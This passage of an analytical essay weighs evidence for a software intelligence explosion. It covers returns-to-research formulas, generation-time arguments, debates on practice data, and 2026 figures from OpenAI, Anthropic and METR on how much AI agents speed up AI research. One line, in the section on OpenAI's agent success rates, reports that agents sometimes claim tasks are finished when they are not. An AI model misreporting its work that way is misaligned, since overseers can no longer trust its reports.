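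The most serious objection to the simple loop is that researchers need computers to train models and test ideas. Running twice as many AI researchers doesn't give them twice as many computers for their experiments.

Thorstad points out that if a tenth of a process can't become faster, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Epoch AI accepts that its model overstates the case for a runaway loop if experiments are a large part of AI research. It also notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates. This may be because better hardware lets researchers try more complicated ideas, in which case software might improve more slowly if hardware stayed the same.

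How much this matters depends on whether additional thought can replace some of the experiments. Researchers might design better tests, make fewer mistakes or learn more from small models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, represents the trade-off with the formula

R = L^α C^(1−α)

where R is research input, L is the labour of AI researchers and C is the computing power available for experiments. (The full version has some constants that don't affect the argument.) The paper sets α at 0.5, so a hundred times as much labour with the same computers gives only ten times as much research input.

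If computing power is fixed, this formula multiplies r by α. With α at 0.5, Stockfish's r falls from 0.825 to about 0.41, and the median for SAT solvers falls from 3.54 to 1.77. Reinforcement learning, computer vision and linear programming all drop below 1. With α at one third, even SAT solvers would be only just above the threshold of 1, at about 1.2. This adjustment weakens the case for an explosion far more than any recorded slowdown in the progress of provers or chess programs.

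The formula could also make an explosion look too likely, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. In Thorstad's arithmetic, some experiments are indispensable and take a fixed time, so extra labour stops helping beyond a certain point. Which assumption is closer to the truth for AI research is an empirical question, and most of the evidence so far is opinion. In interviews that the Forethought paper cites, AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. That suggests considerable room for substitution, but they were guessing about a modest change to the way they work now, which is very different from a thousandfold increase in a company's labour.

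The paper considers replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Its formula accounts for limited computing power and duplicated work, and makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. The paper also cites a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Its final estimate is that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

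### Forethought's estimate for AI research

The Forethought paper tries to estimate r for AI research itself. It starts from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps:

1. It doubles the figure to 2.8, because better training also makes AI systems more capable, which is worth more than additional copies.
2. It raises the figure to 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
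3. It lowers the figure to 3, because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing.
4. It lowers the figure to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which to look for easy new gains.
5. It lowers the figure to 1.2, because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits.

The paper then uses a range from one third of this value to three times this value (0.4 to 3.6). This gives a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation.

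The range reflects the uncertainty, but the 60% depends mostly on where the paper places its middle estimate. Leaving out the doubling in step 1 would lower the final figure to about 0.6, leaving out step 2 would lower it to about 0.8, and leaving out step 4 would raise it to about 2.1. All these adjustments are judgement calls, and people who disagree about a single one can end up on opposite sides of the threshold. The paper describes the exercise as speculative and expresses little confidence in its specific numbers.

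Its simulations are more informative about how a loop with worsening returns behaves. Software can't improve forever, so the paper lowers r a little with every doubling until r reaches zero at an assumed limit, between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements beyond the first systems that can automate AI research. With the middle values, progress speeds up at first, slows once r falls below 1, and finally stops. The paper estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The diminishing returns that skeptics point to are present throughout these simulations, and they determine when the acceleration ends but don't prevent it.

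The exact value of r also makes little difference early on. In the paper's model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p measures the benefit of adding researchers in parallel and has a middle value of 0.3. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 9.2 months if r is 1.1 and 11.1 months if r is 0.9. The first loop speeds up without limit and the second slows down, but they would be hard to tell apart for most of the first year.

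### How long each round takes

In the Jones equation, feedback is continuous, so any improvement immediately increases the research effort behind the next one. Real feedback comes in rounds, because an AI system may find a better way to train its successor, but the discovery brings no benefit until the successor is trained, which can take months.

Ord shows that this delay can prevent singular growth, in which ability reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose every round takes a month and squares the system's ability, so that it goes 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. This growth is much faster than exponential, but ability is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds have happened and each added a finite amount. The same is true if rounds become shorter but can never take less than, say, a day. An r above 1 is therefore not enough for singular growth. The length of the rounds,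 which Ord calls the generation time, must also shrink towards zero fast enough.

Ord doubts that it can. Some rounds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, may already take only seconds. But these changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI system capable, so he expects their gains to run out unless the model also improves. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

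Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI systems took over more of the research and shortened the rounds. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than the one human researchers had managed. It would eventually flatten as the system approached some limit. This is far less dramatic than a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad describes, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But Ord also points out that automation could have large effects without explosive growth. If it made AI research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

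Models like Forethought's also leave out gains in AI systems' intelligence, which could strengthen the feedback loop. Ord notes that a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) starts with AI systems that match human researchers and then tracks only their efficiency. He calls the result a labour explosion because it produces more researchers, not smarter ones. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he regards such models as something of a lower bound. That possibility partly answers Felten's worry that many copies of a mediocre researcher might not equal one brilliant one, though nobody has yet modelled rising intelligence convincingly.

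The dispute over whether to measure progress in efficiency or Elo points matters less in Ord's analysis than it did for chess. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, so switching from efficiency to Elo points can't create or remove singular growth. The choice of scale still matters for milder claims.

Ord's theorem also limits what either side can learn from past returns. Whether a loop eventually reaches infinity depends on all its future rounds, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle it. Suppose an AI system's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, its ability would never reach infinity, even though the first months would look like the start of an explosion towards it. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence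 against. He would also give weight to the generation time, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their training rounds currently take.

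## Is AI research like proving theorems or playing chess?

Premise 4 is that designing better AI is the same kind of task as proving theorems or playing chess. If it isn't, even a perfect estimate of the returns to research on chess programs would be little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. For a long time both sides could argue only by analogy, but in 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

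### Chess programs do not design chess programs

People who think an intelligence explosion is possible point out that Stockfish, a chess program, gained hundreds of rating points without making its developers any better at programming. Its history can show how quickly improving it became harder, but not what happens when a program does the work of improving itself.

The record of an ordinary program can show how quickly improvements get harder to make, but not how much each improvement would raise the productivity of a program that improves itself. Suppose each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before, and the first takes a month. If people whose ability stays the same do the work, the twentieth improvement takes about six months. If the program does the work and each improvement makes it 15% more productive, the twentieth takes about 13 days. If each improvement makes it only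 5% more productive, the twentieth takes nearly two and a half months.

So slowing progress in chess programming doesn't by itself show that AI self-improvement would slow too. Skeptics can still argue that if AI research gets harder as quickly as chess programming did, self-improvement would have to overcome that increase in difficulty. The chess example also gives their opponents no evidence that the feedback is strong. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine did have some feedback, but both relied on parts that only people could improve.

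### Skills that carry over

Another difference is that improving a chess program doesn't make it better at anything else. Chollet thinks this is true of intelligence in general. He argued that every intelligent system is specialised, the octopus in being an octopus and the human in being human. Yudkowsky replied, in a piece MIRI published, that some problems are much broader than others, using programs that predict coin flips as an example.

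One program for predicting coin flips always gives heads a probability of 73%. That is the best possible prediction for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but a bad one for most other coins. A second program adds one to the number of heads so far and divides the result by the number of flips plus two. After 146 heads in 200 flips, it gives heads a probability of 147/202, or about 73%. With a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, it gets to about 7% just as easily. It does slightly worse than the specialised program on the 73% coin and much better on nearly all others.

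The old provers and chess programs were like the first of these, while language models are more like the second. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had no special training in mathematics, and similar models write much of the code for AI experiments. An improvement to a general model can therefore speed up AI research even if its designers were aiming at something else. The coin example can't settle how much an improvement in one area carries over to others, because coins differ from one another far less than mathematics differs from running a company.

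### From ape to human

Yudkowsky also argued from evolution, at greatest length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), that fairly modest biological changes between our ape ancestors and us brought very large gains in ability. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and is made of much the same kinds of cells, yet people have been to the Moon.

Chess programs gain far less than this from three times the computing. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, tripling it adds about 115 points, which gives an expected score of 66% against the old version. Elo points and brains are hardly comparable, but the contrast shows that returns in one field can be a poor guide to returns in another.

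Chollet answers that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He says that children who grow up without human contact do not develop human intelligence. People with brains like ours also lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a city, so much of the gap between us and chimpanzees must come from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. Yudkowsky replies that children have nearly always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could manage without them. That may be right, but it doesn't show how much of our success is due to the brain alone. However, an AI doesn't need to repeat those 100,000 years, because it can start with what people have written down.

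Like Gwern's comparison of humans with cats, the example is about how useful a better brain is, not how hard it is to find one. It gives us good reason to doubt that ability always increases slowly as resources multiply. But apes didn't design their successors, so it tells us little about whether a feedback loop of self-improvement would sustain itself.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion used to cite theorem proving as an example, but after the proofs of 2026 their opponents began citing it instead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled that people who expected a humanlike learner soon were also enthusiastic about training models on one checkable skill after another. He thought this approach was doomed if such a learner was close. Less than a year later, in *The avalanche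 that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

He argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever people can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. AI research also allows this kind of checking and practice, so he expects the same result there.

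Patel even thinks AI research suits machines better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so the invention of group theory matters more to them than the proof of one more conjecture. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and they will use a trick that makes training cheaper even if nobody knows why it works. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers had already recognised the value of one of its main components before they published the design in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have combined the components two years earlier. A persistent machine that knew all the related ideas might find many more such combinations.

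The check Patel relies on most is held-out loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures: GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test set, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

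A machine can measure a model's loss without human judgement, which supports Patel's view. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that the company may not be testing for the next ones. A low loss is therefore easier to verify than the abilities people want. Pachocki still agrees with Patel that mathematics may be a preview of what will happen in AI research, and he thinks many basic advances in training could come as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

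### Are chess and proofs special?

Naam had already drawn the opposite lesson from the same mathematics in a September 2026 essay. He argues that chess, Go and formal proof are ideal for machine learning because a computer can generate unlimited practice material and check every answer almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. He expects AI to become superhuman in such fields and says it already is in some. Most work isn't like that, and he thinks much of AI research isn't either.

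AI research falls somewhere in between. Researchers can check a proof in Lean and know that it is correct. When they have a new training method, they can try it on a small model and measure the loss, but the method may still fail in a model a thousand times larger, and finding out can take weeks and many chips. An AI that needs thousands of rounds of practice can't get them from experiments that large, so it would have to learn from small ones, whose results may not hold for larger models.

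Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, raised a different problem: somebody first has to define the measure. She thinks that turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) proposes several measures besides loss, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also points out that ideas developed to improve one measure tend to be useful elsewhere. Researchers designed the transformer to translate text, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

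Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that more of the progress in the first stage of training came from better data than from better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic text, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning. This is a good reply for the first stage of training, but a less convincing one for later stages, when models train on particular jobs.

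Even in science, checking a good idea can take a very long time. Patel introduces *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, by noting that Copernicus's model of the solar system made worse predictions than the ancient one it eventually replaced. An automated researcher that kept only the ideas that lowered the loss this week would discard any idea that, like Copernicus's, did worse at first. Patel might reply that AI has advanced mostly through smaller steps, and that enough of those would produce an intelligence explosion.

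Skeptics who say that proofs and chess are too unlike AI research for the successes of 2026 to count also weaken their own objection, because the slow decades before those successes shouldn't count either. They could consistently argue that if returns diminish steeply even in the fields that suit machines best, they should be worse elsewhere. Chess fits that argument, but SAT solvers fit it badly, since their estimated returns were higher than those in computer vision, a much messier field.

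### Reed and the limits of practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI research may soon be automated but doubts that this would quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Reed argues that most skills require practice, and that AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise them. Text about a task is usually a poor substitute for doing it, and he compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For many other tasks the records don't exist, and some can't exist until customers try a product, because nobody knows in advance what they will prefer. If he is right, researchers in a sealed data centre could improve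 an AI's test scores for years without learning whether it was better at running a company.

He gives evidence from programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its largest gain on this test, so some of that progress may have been worth less than it looked.

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks an AI would need less practice. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so it is clearly possible to learn far more efficiently than today's AI does. Davidson expects that if an AI could quickly learn law, video games and drug research, its learning method would work almost anywhere, and that a small sample of real tasks would be enough to confirm this. Reed replies that researchers can't tell good general learners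 from bad ones without testing them on a wide range of real problems.

Both positions are speculative, but Reed's has some support from people who build practice environments for models. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that makes them, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts slows the work. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist today. Agents did poorly at this work in OpenAI's figures for autumn 2026, where building environments was among their worst tasks.

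If Reed is right, AI might improve very fast at software and mathematics and slowly at most other work. It would then fall short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, but it would still be part of a feedback loop, because the abilities that improved fastest would be the ones that AI research needs.

### How much AI research can agents do?

The direct measurements bear on either how much today's AI speeds up research or whether the loop could sustain itself with staff and computing fixed. People often confuse the two. The second requires returns to research, r, of at least 1. A large speed-up doesn't imply a self-sustaining loop. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research this year. If the next model raises that factor from 2 to 2.1 while the work becomes 10% harder, progress slows to 1.9 times the original pace.

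OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the work agents can do. It grouped the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents by how long they would take a person, and estimated how often the agents succeeded without help. In the September report, as Naam describes it, agents succeeded at 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. People had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

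OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (updated 18 November) showed that success on longer tasks rose rapidly from March to October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from that update with others from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

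| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Agents also report some tasks as finished when they aren't. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently complete work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

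Naam compares these rates with METR's benchmark, which measures the longest coding tasks that a model can do with a given reliability. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, could do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Inside OpenAI, the comparable figure for the first seven months of 2026 was about 15 minutes. By November the gap had grown. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates the benchmark to 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

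This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, but the ratio depends on the choice of 80% reliability as the threshold. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so at 50% reliability they could handle tasks of perhaps two hours. Some tasks may fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions. If 14% of even the shortest tasks failed this way, a small further loss would bring success below 80%, and the length of task the agents could handle at 80% reliability would barely increase even as they got much better at long tasks.

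Reliability still matters because fully automated research would require agents to complete long chains of steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 86% of the time completes ten in a row only 22% of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and try again. So whether agents can take over research depends partly on how well they can check their own work, which is what Patel and Naam disagree about.

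People also still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training said that people came up with all the main ideas in their areas for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But Naam points out that Anthropic's graph of these figures shows no tasks that Claude completed entirely by itself.

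These success rates don't directly measure a speed-up, but a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers comes closer. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but much smaller than someone might guess from seeing a researcher run sixteen agents at once.

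### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure from inside a company how much its AI R&D has sped up. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

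METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

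Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker outside Anthropic.

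The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fitted well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump from a larger model wouldn't show that AI had sped up the research, but the steeper slope afterwards might.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this very uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's survey produced the same figure, though from a quite different question. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates, saying that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's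 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because making each person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If the staff are even roughly right, other things must be limiting progress.

METR gives reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than on other work, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation could raise them more.

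Outsiders can't judge most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full statement. Naam calls the removals irresponsible for a company that says its progress may soon double because of AI. The evidence may well be stronger than what the public can see, but readers have to trust METR on that.

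METR's other conclusion matters more for an intelligence explosion. It saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing would stop progress in the next 12 months. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings as a warning that AI could take over the research entirely in less than a year. But METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it had no confidence in its current view. A company's research can also speed up for a year without a self-sustaining loop if the company keeps adding resources.

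### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Resources did increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But running agents also takes computing, and this use has grown very quickly at the companies that have published figures. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents cost just over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In October, they cost $2,400 a day.

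The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it had required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their result is compatible with METR's, because progress can speed up despite diminishing returns if spending rises fast enough. It is more direct evidence about an intelligence explosion than METR's, since a loop that needs ever more money from outside isn't sustaining itself. But it doesn't rule one out, because r can be above 1 even when each step takes more research than the one before.

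In September Naam judged that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, then r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, below even the estimates for the US economy as a whole. He based this partly on how little agents had increased the number of experiments. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens as before, but each ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling the tokens leads to about 7% more experiments.

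That comparison is weaker than it looks. Much of what agents do, such as writing code or analysing results, may improve an experiment without increasing the number of experiments. Experiments also need chips, which using more tokens doesn't provide, and OpenAI linked the rise in experiments partly to an increase in available computing power. The figures do support the view that computing power limits AI research, which was already the best argument against a simple software loop.

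In a follow-up essay, Naam addresses the claim that millions of AI researchers working in parallel would make up for the growing difficulty of the work. He grants that more agents finish many jobs sooner. But on hard problems in the experiments he reviews, each time the number of agents was multiplied by the same factor, the gain was the same small amount or less. If results grow with the logarithm of the number of agents, going from a thousand agents to a million only doubles the results. Returns that low could not sustain a loop in which each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

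Models of an intelligence explosion assume that extra effort speeds up progress much more than this. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the Stockfish data, doubling the effort made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Naam seems right that 2.6 is optimistic, although Stockfish is only one program and the effort was test games rather than research labour.

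The success of OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't refute Naam because, as he points out, it doesn't show what the additional agents contributed, and nobody has published a comparable run with 100 agents. He also admits that the experiments are few and imperfect.

A larger gap in his argument is that these experiments add copies of the same model, while in a real feedback loop the models would improve too. Astra solved Yuen's problem in quantum computing, for example, which more copies of GPT-5.5 might never have done. So the results on parallel agents are strong evidence against an explosion that depends only on running more copies, but much weaker evidence against one in which each generation is also more intelligent. Naam thinks such a loop would need conceptual breakthroughs and doubts that current models can supply them.

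To measure the loop directly, a company would have to hold its staff and computing power fixed while successive models took over the research, and record how long each doubling of efficiency took. No company has published anything like this. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, who led the work on returns to research, gave a chance of around 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, put the chance above 50%.
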